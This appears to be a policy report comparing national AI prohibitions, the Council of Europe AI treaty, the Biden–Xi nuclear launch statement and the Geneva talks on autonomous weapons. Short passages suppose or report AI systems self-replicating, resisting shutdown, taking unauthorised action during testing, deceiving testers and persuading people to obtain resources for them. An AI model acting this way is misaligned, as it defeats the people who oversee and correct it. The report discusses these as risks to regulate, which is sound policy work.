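An AI agent might copy itself to a second server to finish a job, with its user's approval and without harming anyone. The Emirati principle would not apply, because the agent has neither hurt nor deceived anyone. The copy would satisfy India's rule if the user was entitled to approve it. In New South Wales, it could be a breach, depending on how strictly an agency limits replication. Under the EU Code, whether the copy is allowed would depend on the developer's own risk framework.

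A careful company could obey all four rules, but they share no trigger or threshold, so complying with one is no evidence of complying with the others. Each also requires a regulator to examine something different: an injury, a switch, an approval record or a company's reasoning. Negotiators could not merge the rules by agreeing on a midpoint, so somebody would have to choose one approach and persuade the other governments to rewrite their rules around it.

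### Why governments limit uses

The data suggest several reasons why officials mostly limit uses of AI, though Schwab and colleagues did not ask them. One is that the law often already forbids the conduct. The prohibitions cluster in manipulation, children's safety and human rights, where statutes identify who is responsible and an authority already enforces them, so a legislature can cover the AI version with an amendment. For example, all of Britain's binding provisions in the study are in the Online Safety Act and the Crime and Policing Act, and none places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

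Governments also regulate the people they can reach. By definition, none of the twenty jurisdictions hosts a frontier developer. A financial regulator in Seoul or Abu Dhabi can summon a bank that uses a chatbot much more easily than it can summon the American or Chinese company that trained the model.

A ban on a capability also needs a test, and the tests are not ready to support such a ban. The study found 136 provisions on evaluating AI, six of them in binding law. Most of the provisions that call for safety testing don't specify a benchmark, a threshold or what counts as failure. Only two provisions mention "human uplift" testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do. A limit on help with biological weapons would depend on that measurement.

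Computing power is easier to measure, but governments use it for a different purpose and set different thresholds. South Korea's threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and a model must also be state of the art and pose a severe enough risk to fall within the Korean category. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would face extra duties in the EU but fall outside Korea's category.

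Finally, a use limit preserves the benefits of a general-purpose system. The recitals to the nudification ban state that it should not stop providers from developing the ability to generate images, and they protect medical uses such as anatomical simulations. Hospitals, film studios and most of the software industry would have opposed a ban on the ability itself.

### What use limits miss

A limit on use works best when early breaches are survivable. If a nudification app appears, a victim can complain and a regulator can order the provider to withdraw it. The order doesn't undo the harm to the first victims, which may last for years, but it can protect others. Once someone releases an engineered pathogen, it may be too late to protect others. A court can imprison whoever released it and fine the company whose model helped, but neither penalty would stop an epidemic.

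Loss of control poses a further difficulty because the user may have done nothing wrong. If a system resists shutdown while carrying out an innocent instruction, the user has not broken a rule against using AI for a forbidden purpose.

Article 5 forbids placing certain systems on the market, so a regulator can act before anybody uses one. Schwab and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they argue that, because most prohibitions concern conduct, "enforcement waits on harm". Their study groups bans on release and bans on use together under conduct, although a ban on release takes effect much earlier.

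Even a ban on release would not prevent harm that occurs on the developer's premises. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people during testing. The institute recorded 19 such events in ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. Thieves could also steal a dangerous model before its release. To prevent either, a rule would have to apply during training and internal testing, before the model has any customers.

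Capability limits also have gaps. Models may deceive their testers, and the experts in London warned that even a model without direct access to money or servers might persuade a person to obtain them for it. They also expected governments to claim national security exemptions. They suggested tightening restrictions at earlier milestones, much like the early-warning thresholds in the Venice statement. This would give regulators some margin for a mistaken test result, which an outright limit at the point of danger does not.

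Limits on use are probably enough for most of what Article 5 covers. The case for also limiting capabilities is strongest for the few risks where the first failure would do too much harm for a government to wait and learn from it.

### How much text is there for a treaty?

National law covers those risks least. Schwab and colleagues compared the 127 prohibitions with the risk areas that the London experts had identified, apart from autonomous weapons. About 54% fitted one of those areas, and only 43% fitted the shorter list used by the Global Call. The researchers found one prohibition on AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on offensive cyber capabilities or on AI systems running critical infrastructure by themselves. They found more prohibitions on loss of control, but nearly three quarters of these are from the United Arab Emirates.

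The paper concludes that negotiators would struggle to find national practice to build on for the gravest risks, and it presents this gap as a reason for international agreement. One of its authors works at The Future Society, which helped to launch the Global Call. A sceptical diplomat could read the same gap as a sign that governments do not want these limits. The data cannot show which reading is right, because a missing law may reflect opposition, inattention or a belief that only an international rule would work.

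The count also understates how much law already exists. The researchers included a general law only if its text specifically extended to AI. This excluded ordinary laws against hacking and statutes that make it a crime to produce a biological weapon by any means. A terrorist who uses a chatbot to make nerve gas is already a criminal in most countries, but treaty negotiators would find little existing legal text on what the chatbot's developer must do.

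The sample also leaves out the United States and China, and a treaty on frontier models would need both. Schwab and colleagues therefore excluded California's SB 53, which sets duties for frontier developers concerning "catastrophic risk".

Earlier treaties suggest that existing national text helps but is not essential. The Pentagon adopted its policy on blinding lasers before the treaty banning them, but the United States passed its criminal law on biological weapons long after the convention against them.

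The paper also warns that an absolute treaty ban would not fit easily into the law of countries that write conditional bans. A national implementation clause can reduce this problem by letting each state choose its own legal form for the ban. However, the resulting laws would be uneven, and a developer could look for the weakest.

Governments could improve their own rules before any treaty exists. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. Schwab and colleagues suggest adding whatever is missing to existing laws. Dubai's international financial centre did this in 2026, when it created a certification scheme to check compliance with conditional bans it had issued in 2023.

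Negotiators could also borrow from the nudification rule, which applies to the provider, covers abilities nobody intended, and lets a regulator judge the safeguards. A similar clause could forbid releasing a model if substantial help with a biological weapon is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the safeguards are inadequate. However, its drafters would have to change the standard for adequate safeguards. Under the recitals, safeguards can be adequate if they "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden output, even though some will get through. For a weapon that could start an epidemic, governments would have to decide how small a chance of failure they could accept, a decision the EU has so far left to developers.

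## The Council of Europe treaty: binding states but not directly companies

Governments have negotiated one binding treaty on AI, but it is not yet in force. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. Countries outside Europe can also join the treaty, which would oblige governments to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It lets them choose how to deal with companies and does not name any AI practice they must ban.

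### Signatures and ratifications

Twenty states and the EU have signed the treaty, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Fifteen of the states belong to the Council of Europe, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The other five are the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. China did not take part in the negotiations.

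The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, and Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The Council of Europe had listed no others by 9 November. Wahl, in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, explains that the treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Because the EU is not a member, at least two of the three remaining ratifications must come from members.

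### What Article 3 covers

Article 3 of the treaty, in the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), sets different rules for different kinds of activity:

| Activity | What a party must do |
|---|---|
| AI work by public authorities, or by companies acting for them | Apply the treaty |
| Other AI work by companies | "Address risks and impacts", by applying the treaty's main chapters or by "other appropriate measures" |
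| Protecting national security | Nothing under this treaty, but other international law still applies |
| Research on systems not yet available for use | Nothing, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| National defence | Nothing; the subject is outside the treaty |

If a welfare ministry hires a firm to score benefit claims with AI, the treaty applies in full to that work. If the same firm sells a credit-scoring tool to a bank, the government only has to "address" the risks. When it signs or ratifies, each party must declare how it will do this. Norway declared that it would apply the treaty's obligations to private companies. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without specifying any. The EU said it would apply the main chapters to companies through the AI Act. Two months later it postponed that law's main duties for high-risk systems, so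 a declaration's practical value depends on what the party does with its own laws. A party can also amend its declaration at any time.

The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) states that "other appropriate measures" need not involve new legislation and can include voluntary measures, but they must do more than acknowledge a risk. A government might therefore try to meet its duty by persuading developers to sign a pledge like the Seoul commitments. The treaty obligation would then reach developers only as a promise they can revise. Another party to the treaty could dispute this reading, because the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

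The national security exclusion is optional: a party "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to such work, but may. It also covers only the security use of a system. If an intelligence agency and a public hospital use the same model, the treaty still covers the hospital's use. It also covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, though governments can interpret "national security" broadly. The defence exclusion is absolute. Its drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which states had already agreed to, and this presumably spared them an argument about military AI.

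The research exclusion matters most for loss of control. A test in which a model copied itself inside a sealed laboratory would probably fall outside the treaty, even if the result was worrying, but the treaty might cover a test in which an AI agent attacked a real computer system.

### A duty to consider a ban

Article 16 requires governments to have measures to identify, prevent and reduce the risks of AI. These include testing before first use "where appropriate". The article's fourth paragraph comes closest to a red line, requiring each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for "certain uses" of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

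The paragraph only requires governments to assess whether a ban or other measure is needed. Suppose a government concludes that live facial recognition at protests is incompatible with freedom of assembly. It must then consider a ban, but it could issue guidance to the police instead and still comply with this paragraph, though perhaps not with its other human rights obligations. A government that never reaches that conclusion has no duty to make the assessment. The paragraph sets no deadline and does not require anyone to publish the assessment. It applies to uses of AI, so it does not cover capabilities such as self-replication.

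In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a Global Public Policy Institute study, Hoxtell (2025) summarises the provision as meaning that authorities should be allowed to impose bans. Governments could already do so without a treaty, and Article 22 confirms that they may protect people more than the treaty requires. Campaign groups such as Access Now wanted explicit prohibitions on unacceptable uses but did not get them. Hoxtell does credit civil society with the requirement, in the same article as the provision on bans, to assess AI's impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

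Many of the treaty's other duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, "maintain" lets a government rely on existing laws, and the measures can include non-binding guidance. On the three scales of Abbott and colleagues, the treaty is high on obligation but low on precision and delegation. It creates no court or inspectorate, though parties must set up independent national bodies to oversee compliance and must report within two years to a conference of the parties, which can make recommendations and help settle disputes.

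Like the 1985 ozone convention, the AI treaty could gain a more precise protocol later. Its preamble anticipates "further instruments" on specific issues, and one of these could list practices to be banned. But the parties would have to negotiate that list from scratch, because Article 16 doesn't contain one.

### How negotiators settled the question of companies

Hoxtell reconstructed the negotiations partly from interviews. The drafting committee first met in April 2022, but serious talks began only in spring 2023, because the European Commission was waiting for EU governments to agree its instructions. The committee published drafts in February, July and December 2023 and finished in March 2024. Whether the treaty should cover private companies was one of the most contentious questions throughout. Negotiators debated two models and adopted neither in its pure form:

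| | Opt-in | Opt-out | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | The treaty does not cover private companies | The treaty covers them | Every party must address the risks they create |
| A government's choice | It may extend the treaty to them | It may exempt them | It may apply the treaty or take other measures |
| Main supporters | United States, Canada, Japan, United Kingdom | European Commission | Compromise |

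Under either model, a government could have left its companies outside the treaty. Under the opt-out model, it would have had to announce that it was exempting them from a human rights agreement. Hoxtell reports that the final text allowed the United States to sign without the political inconvenience of such an announcement. This is unusually direct evidence that wording affected what a government could accept, because the two models could have had the same legal result.

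The American position came from domestic politics. Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, and President Biden's executive order applied largely to federal agencies. American negotiators said from the beginning that they could accept binding rules only on public uses of AI, including work by contractors. The setting may have mattered too. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that negotiating within the Council of Europe affected how the treaty covers public authorities and private companies.

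Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in approach prevailed, and in places describes the treaty as excluding the private sector. That goes too far, because a government that did nothing about private companies would comply with a pure opt-in treaty but would breach Article 3. The Commission also secured the requirement that each party declare its approach. Hoxtell also credits the EU with the coverage of contractors, but notes that this was mostly uncontentious for the United States.

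The EU had little reason to insist on stricter rules for companies, since the AI Act would regulate companies in its market anyway. Germany, France, Spain and several other members thought wide participation mattered more than an ambitious text. Companies saw little to fear, and fewer of their representatives attended after the July 2023 draft. Campaign groups could comment on drafts, but governments kept them out of the group that wrote the treaty.

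The two sides' roles were reversed on national security. The United States wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that governments such as China's could not join without accepting limits on their security agencies. The Commission had no mandate to agree, because EU members had insisted on exempting national security from the AI Act. The United States gave way, but campaigners secured a condition that exempted activities must still respect international law.

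### Three routes to a developer

A limit can reach a developer through a treaty, a regulation or a voluntary pledge.

| | Treaty | Regulation | Pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds in law | States that ratify it | Developers and others in the market | Nobody |
| What must happen before it reaches a developer | Enough states ratify, then each passes or adapts its own rules | A legislature passes it and it takes effect | The developer agrees |
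| Who can act if a developer crosses the limit | A national authority, if the state has given it the power | The regulator | Customers, investors and the press |
| Where it applies | In every state that joins | In one market | Wherever the developer chooses to apply it |
| Example | Framework Convention | EU AI Act | Seoul commitments |

All three examples date from 2024, and the Council of Europe adopted the treaty four days before the first companies agreed to the Seoul commitments. The AI Act's first bans took effect within a year, but the treaty does not yet bind anyone.

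A treaty's advantages may justify the longer wait. It can commit many governments to the same rule and, unlike a pledge by companies, can restrict what governments themselves do with AI. But if a government never puts a treaty limit into national law, a developer there might not break any law by crossing it. Other states could complain to that government, which might reply that it had taken "appropriate measures".

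How much a treaty ends up restricting developers therefore depends heavily on the verb in its national implementation clause. The Biological Weapons Convention requires member states to "prohibit and prevent" the banned activities, so they can choose the means but not the result. The AI treaty requires them to "address" the risks from private companies, so states can largely choose both the means and the result.

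Governments can also influence developers by buying from them. According to the explanatory report, the treaty's coverage of contractors includes public procurement. A ministry that buys a chatbot might have to write the treaty's requirements into the contract, even in a country that does not regulate private AI. A developer that wanted the contract would have to accept them, though only for that work. This would do little about a dangerous model that the developer never sold to a government.

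### Did flexible wording save the treaty or empty it?

Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiations, argued that AI rules had to be binding but flexible enough for countries to adapt them to their own legal systems. Broad principles may also last longer than rules about particular technologies. Hoxtell compares the treaty with the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which remains relevant after more than two decades. Papua New Guinea and Kazakhstan joined that convention in 2026. The comparison only partly supports the case for broad principles, though, because the cybercrime convention is flexible about technology but requires states to criminalise specific acts, such as breaking into a computer.

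Critics thought the compromises had removed the treaty's purpose. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, warned that leaving companies out "would send a dangerous signal", and other campaigners argued that most of the risks come from how private companies design and use AI. Access Now feared that the treaty would be a declaration of principles with little binding force. Hoxtell takes a middle position, arguing that the features that made the treaty politically possible may also weaken it in practice.

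So far the flexibility has brought signatures but few legal commitments. The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan all pressed for looser wording on companies. All four have signed, but none has ratified. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. The EU, the largest party to ratify, did not need the flexibility and has promised to apply the treaty to companies. But ratification can take years, and the change of government in Washington would probably have stalled a stricter treaty too.

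A stricter text might have kept all four countries from signing. The treaty would then have been mainly European, with little effect on the American companies that train many of the most capable models, except when they sold in Europe. The critics' case is stronger on Article 16, which does not ban any specific use of AI. Even the United States accepted binding rules for public authorities, so negotiators could have banned a specific use in every government's own work and still let each country decide how to regulate its companies.

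## Military limits addressed to states: nuclear launch and autonomous weapons

The Council of Europe's AI treaty does not cover national defence, so governments have discussed limits on military AI elsewhere. In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose protocols include the ban on blinding lasers, has 128 parties. They have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, and on 21 November 2026 they agreed to begin developing rules, without deciding whether the rules would be binding.

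Military limits avoid one weakness of the Beijing red lines, because states command their armies and can promise directly what they will do. But governments disagree about what "human control" means.

### One sentence from Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). An official Chinese summary made a similar point, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

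The sentence does not mention AI, although the sentences on either side of it do. Read alone, it would also apply to an old-fashioned computer programmed to fire missiles, which is an advantage because nobody has to decide which software counts as AI. But the word "affirmed" creates no duty, and the sentence leaves out most of what a government would need to apply it.

It does not define human control. Suppose an AI system reports incoming missiles and recommends a counterattack, and a president with six minutes to decide approves it without any way to check the report. A human made that decision only in a limited sense. A president might also authorise a computer in advance to retaliate if an attack destroys the capital. One government could call that human control because a person gave the order, while another could say that control ended once the person was no longer involved.

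The sentence also provides no way to check compliance. Nuclear states keep their launch procedures secret, and software that can fire a missile by itself may look the same from outside as software that needs an order to fire.

Finally, the two presidents' statement covers only "the decision to use" the weapons. A nuclear command system also includes the satellites and radars that detect an attack, the analysts who interpret the data and the networks that carry orders. AI could do much of this work without contradicting the statement. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the possible integration of AI into the wider system of nuclear command, control and communications "a recipe for catastrophe". He added that the decision to use nuclear weapons must rest with human beings alone.

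Press reports soon turned the sentence into a limit on AI. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that humans "and not artificial intelligence" should make the decisions, which is a fair summary in context. Dawn's headline, *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024), went further. AI campaigners commonly propose keeping AI out of launch decisions altogether, which is stricter in a different way. The table shows what each version would rule out if a government took it literally.

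| Wording | AI that launches a weapon on its own initiative | AI that advises a president to launch | AI that guides a missile in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Human control over the decision" (White House) | Yes | No | No |
| Humans "and not artificial intelligence" decide (Reuters) | Yes | No | No |
| "No AI control over nuclear weapons" (Dawn) | Yes | Probably not | Probably |
| AI stays out of launch decisions (campaign proposal) | Yes | Yes | No |

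A campaigner who cites Lima as a precedent for banning AI from nuclear command is therefore claiming more than the presidents affirmed, and any diplomat with the readout can point this out. It is safer to cite the sentence for what it covers and then argue for extending it to advice and early warning.

Neither president presented the sentence as a red line. Xi did use the term in Lima, but to warn the United States about four other subjects, including Taiwan.

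### Nuclear powers at the United Nations

*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes Guterres's June 2025 report on military AI. The report urged every state with nuclear weapons to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision to use them. This commitment is wider than the one made in Lima because it covers all the nuclear powers and mentions machines.

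That December the General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in general by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The resolution's main decision was to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while Britain, France and Pakistan co-sponsored it. China neither voted against it nor abstained.

The American vote came a year after the Lima statement, under a new president. It did not withdraw the sentence on nuclear launch, since the resolution dealt with a much larger subject. But a state that affirms one sentence about nuclear launch may still oppose even discussing military AI at the UN, and a joint statement by two presidents does not bind their successors.

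### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

A group of government experts in Geneva has led the talks since 2017 on autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention once activated. In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave the group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant drafting the contents before deciding whether they would form a treaty. The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text", a draft that he kept updating.

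Many supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want any use of them to remain under "meaningful human control". Bruun and colleagues cite the example of a draft protocol submitted in 2023 by fourteen states, more than half of them Latin American. These states think international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already requires such control. Bruun and colleagues explain that "meaningful human control" implies a person constantly making analytical decisions. That would be hard to reconcile with, say, a ship's gun that has seconds to shoot down an incoming missile.

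Eleven European states, including France and Germany, preferred to say that the human involvement required depends on the context. A gun firing at missiles over open sea might need less supervision than a drone searching for vehicles in a town. In den Bosch tried to bridge the two positions with "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Most states endorsed it in 2025, partly because it included both "control" and "judgment". A person might be able to stop a weapon without having judged whether the attack is lawful, or might judge the attack lawful but have no way to stop it.

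Governments objected to individual words for different reasons:

| Wording | Who objected | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping "lethal" in the definition | Most states | It might exempt weapons that injure people or destroy objects |
| Deleting "lethal" | China, Israel, Russia, United States | The word is in the group's title and mandate |
| Adding "identify" to "select and engage" | Britain, New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland | Selecting a target already includes identifying it, so the extra word could narrow the definition |
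| Leaving out "identify" | India, Japan, Singapore | The definition might then cover guided missiles |
| Treating human control as an existing legal requirement | United States | Control and judgment are useful guidance but not law |
| "Context-appropriate human control and judgment" | India, Israel | It was unclear whether the phrase applied to design, deployment and use alike |

Each disputed word affects which weapons a future instrument would cover. The group kept the word "lethal" and, based on a suggestion by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), added that a system is not exempt merely because someone can use it without killing. Israel and the United States initially supported this.

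The legal force of the phrase on human control changed more than its vocabulary did:

| Text | Phrase | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Draft of November 2024 | "Context-appropriate human control and judgement" | A ban on using systems that operate without it |
| Draft of December 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | It "is needed" to ensure compliance with the law, and states "should ensure" it |
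| Final report of September 2026 | "Control and human judgment" | The chair called it a requirement; Türkiye said it set no new legal standard |

The 2024 draft, as summarised in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, would have banned using the weapons without human control. A year later, the draft said that states should arrange for human control. In den Bosch also moved the phrase from the part on existing law to the part on autonomous weapons. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, he explained that the first part dealt only with existing obligations. The move suited the American argument that human control is not yet a legal requirement.

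The 2026 change in word order may also matter. In "human judgement and control", "human" describes both nouns, but in "control and human judgment" it describes only "judgment", so a government could argue that software may supply the control. The delegates may not have intended this, but lawyers often argue from such details.

Hours before the group adopted the report, Türkiye's delegate said the phrase should not "be read as requiring constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript. She also said that the word "must" in the report bound each state only to the extent of its existing obligations. Russia agreed in principle that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law. But in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting that September, its delegate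 said the "specific forms and methods" should be left to states. Russia could therefore accept almost any phrase about human control and decide for itself what the phrase required.

The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the November conference, still used the older term, calling on states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

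Support has grown for a two-part structure, with a ban on autonomous weapons that nobody can use in compliance with humanitarian law and conditions on all the others. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025 draft) shows how the experts tried to set out this structure.

Its bans cover weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or are "otherwise incapable" of lawful use. They also cover any use where an attack's effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. States "shall refrain" from making or acquiring weapons they cannot use lawfully, but they may keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures.

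Much of this restates existing law, which forbids indiscriminate weapons. That made the ban acceptable to governments that see no need for new rules, but also limits what it adds. A state that believes its drones can distinguish soldiers from farmers will conclude that the drones are not banned. The rule on anticipating effects is more useful, because an investigator could ask what the commander expected the weapon to hit and what tests supported that expectation.

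For weapons outside the ban, the draft lists measures that states "should" take:

- a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations
- limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks
- no significant change to the mission by the system itself without human intervention, including through machine learning
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a self-destruct mechanism
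- a defined perimeter, and use only against "military objects"

These measures define human control more precisely than the words "meaningful" or "context-appropriate" do. If an officer limits a drone to ten square kilometres, two hours and three attacks, an investigator can compare those limits with the flight log. However, the draft does not set the figures, and the list is only a recommendation.

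The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) backed the July 2026 version as a basis for negotiations but identified two serious gaps. One was that this version no longer limited targets to those that are military "by nature", such as tanks and warships. The ICRC's example was a civilian bus that soldiers borrow for a day. A weapon programmed to attack it might strike after the soldiers have left and the passengers have returned.

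The other gap was the lack of any ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC proposed forbidding systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with target profiles that represent people. The quoted phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in earlier treaties, so states have already agreed to part of the wording. Of these proposals, this ban comes closest to a true red line because it would apply however accurate the weapon was. An investigator could often tell from a weapon's sensors and target profile whether it was built to target people. A government that expects to use such weapons would find this ban much harder to accept than one on weapons that are already illegal.

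### A definition based on capability

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and other technology "operating together" and "capable of" finding, choosing and fatally attacking a target without a human operator stepping in.

The words "capable of" settled whether to define a system by its purpose or by its capabilities, a question that also arises for general-purpose AI models. The group had considered definitions based on a system's intended purpose or primary function but did not adopt them. In den Bosch said that the deciding factor is what a system can do. A manufacturer could not escape the definition by calling a drone a surveillance device if it can also find and kill people by itself. The laser protocol's wording, "specifically designed", would have left more room for that argument.

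Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2026 post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues that this phrase kept out equipment with only a loose connection to the weapon. For example, a military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it. Under the later wording, "operating together", parts of a sensor network could count as parts of a weapon because they might feed data to one. States might then have to review the legality of equipment that nobody thinks of as a weapon.

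The group reached consensus on the new wording without agreeing on its scope. In den Bosch said that it had the same meaning as the old wording but avoided a term that delegations understood differently. Sari doubts this and expects the question to return in future negotiations.

Supporters of a treaty had to lower their demands to get the report. In its statement to the final session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged states to adopt the July draft or a stronger one and warned that "anything less" would undo their progress. Austria later said that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still judged the weaker text a "sufficient foundation" for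 negotiations.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's review conference in November had to decide what to do with the report. Most governments wanted a treaty. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution asking the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine countries abstained (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). But the CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

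The United States voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and against its successor in 2025. Bruun and colleagues think the change of administration probably helps explain the shift, along with international tensions and objections to the text. Reuters reported in March 2026 that the United States and Russia both argue that existing law is enough.

Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had proposed negotiating a "draft protocol" by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the text through the final days of the conference. Løvold favours a treaty, and part of his account relies on what delegates told him about closed meetings.

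| Time | What states would do | What they would produce | What it would contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schialer's proposal, 23 October | Negotiate | A draft protocol by 2028 | Left to the negotiators |
| Thursday 19 November | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol", or an "instrument or instruments" | Mainly clarified or codified law, with new rules "where necessary" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" | Existing law, measures to implement it and further rules "where appropriate" |
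| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus" | "An instrument" | "Prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" | Not stated |

Russia reportedly refused both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation is said to have told others that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. If so, replacing "negotiate" with "elaborate" let him accept a text he would otherwise have had to block. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, confirmed part of this account in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), saying that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate".

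A mandate to "elaborate" a text can still lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the finished treaty in 2024. The change from "protocol" to "instrument" in Geneva was more damaging. A CCW protocol binds the states that accept it, whereas an instrument could be a set of voluntary guidelines, which Russia and the United States had preferred. The experts now have two years to draft the instrument's contents, and any party can still refuse to make them binding.

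The mandate does not include the two-part structure, but the president's description of the work does. Thöni told AFP that the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate instead. The Stop Killer Robots coalition called the mandate "watered-down", and Løvold concluded that governments serious about a treaty would have to negotiate it elsewhere. Three days after the decision, Guterres repeated his call to launch negotiations on a binding instrument, so he evidently did not think the conference had launched them.

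### Why the nuclear sentence came sooner

Biden and Xi had only to agree with each other, while the Geneva talks needed the consent of 128 states. The presidents were also only issuing a statement, with no further steps attached, whereas most governments in Geneva wanted a treaty that would restrict their weapons.

The Geneva experts moved faster when they aimed for a general principle. By 2019 they had agreed that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained". This principle is about as vague as the Lima sentence, but it covers far more weapons and came five years earlier. Russia, China and the United States all belong to the CCW, and none of them blocked the principle. The two presidents might still be negotiating if they had tried to define human control of nuclear weapons and allow inspections.

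Shared interest probably explains most of the rest. Both countries would suffer terribly from a mistaken launch, and neither president had much reason to want a computer to make that decision for him. Sullivan described the sentence as evidence that the two rivals could "manage risk in vital areas", according to the White House transcript. By contrast, governments expect advantages from autonomous weapons. Russia told the preparatory meeting that such systems could reduce the harm from attacks, and AFP reported that countries with the technology were reluctant to be constrained.

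The narrow wording helped by keeping the sentence within that shared interest. It left out early warning and decision support, where a military might want AI because it works faster than people. Acceptance of a version that included those systems would be better evidence of how far the two governments' interests overlap, while a refusal would suggest that the agreement depended on the narrow scope.

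A drafter could reasonably copy the approach by choosing one decision that every government already wants to leave to humans. The risk is that states agree only to what they would have done anyway.

### Did vague terms help the weapons talks?

Vague terms helped the experts finish their report. Türkiye opposed any step towards a binding treaty, but it joined the consensus because it could read "control and human judgment" as adding nothing to the law. Austria also joined, though it wanted the text to become the basis of a treaty. Wording that settled whether human control was a legal duty would have lost the support of one of them.

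Flexible wording left the main disagreement unresolved. In November, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, governments had a detailed text but still disagreed about whether it described existing law, new law or good practice. They had also been waiting for the result, and Bruun and colleagues found that the experts' mandate had made states cautious in other forums, including the General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a resolution. Supporters of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions had left the CCW and negotiated their treaties without the states that objected. Flexible wording may have delayed a similar move on autonomous weapons by keeping hopes of consensus alive.

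A treaty made that way could be clearer, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munition treaty. Governments would have to decide whether a strict rule among willing states is better than a loose one that includes the main military powers.

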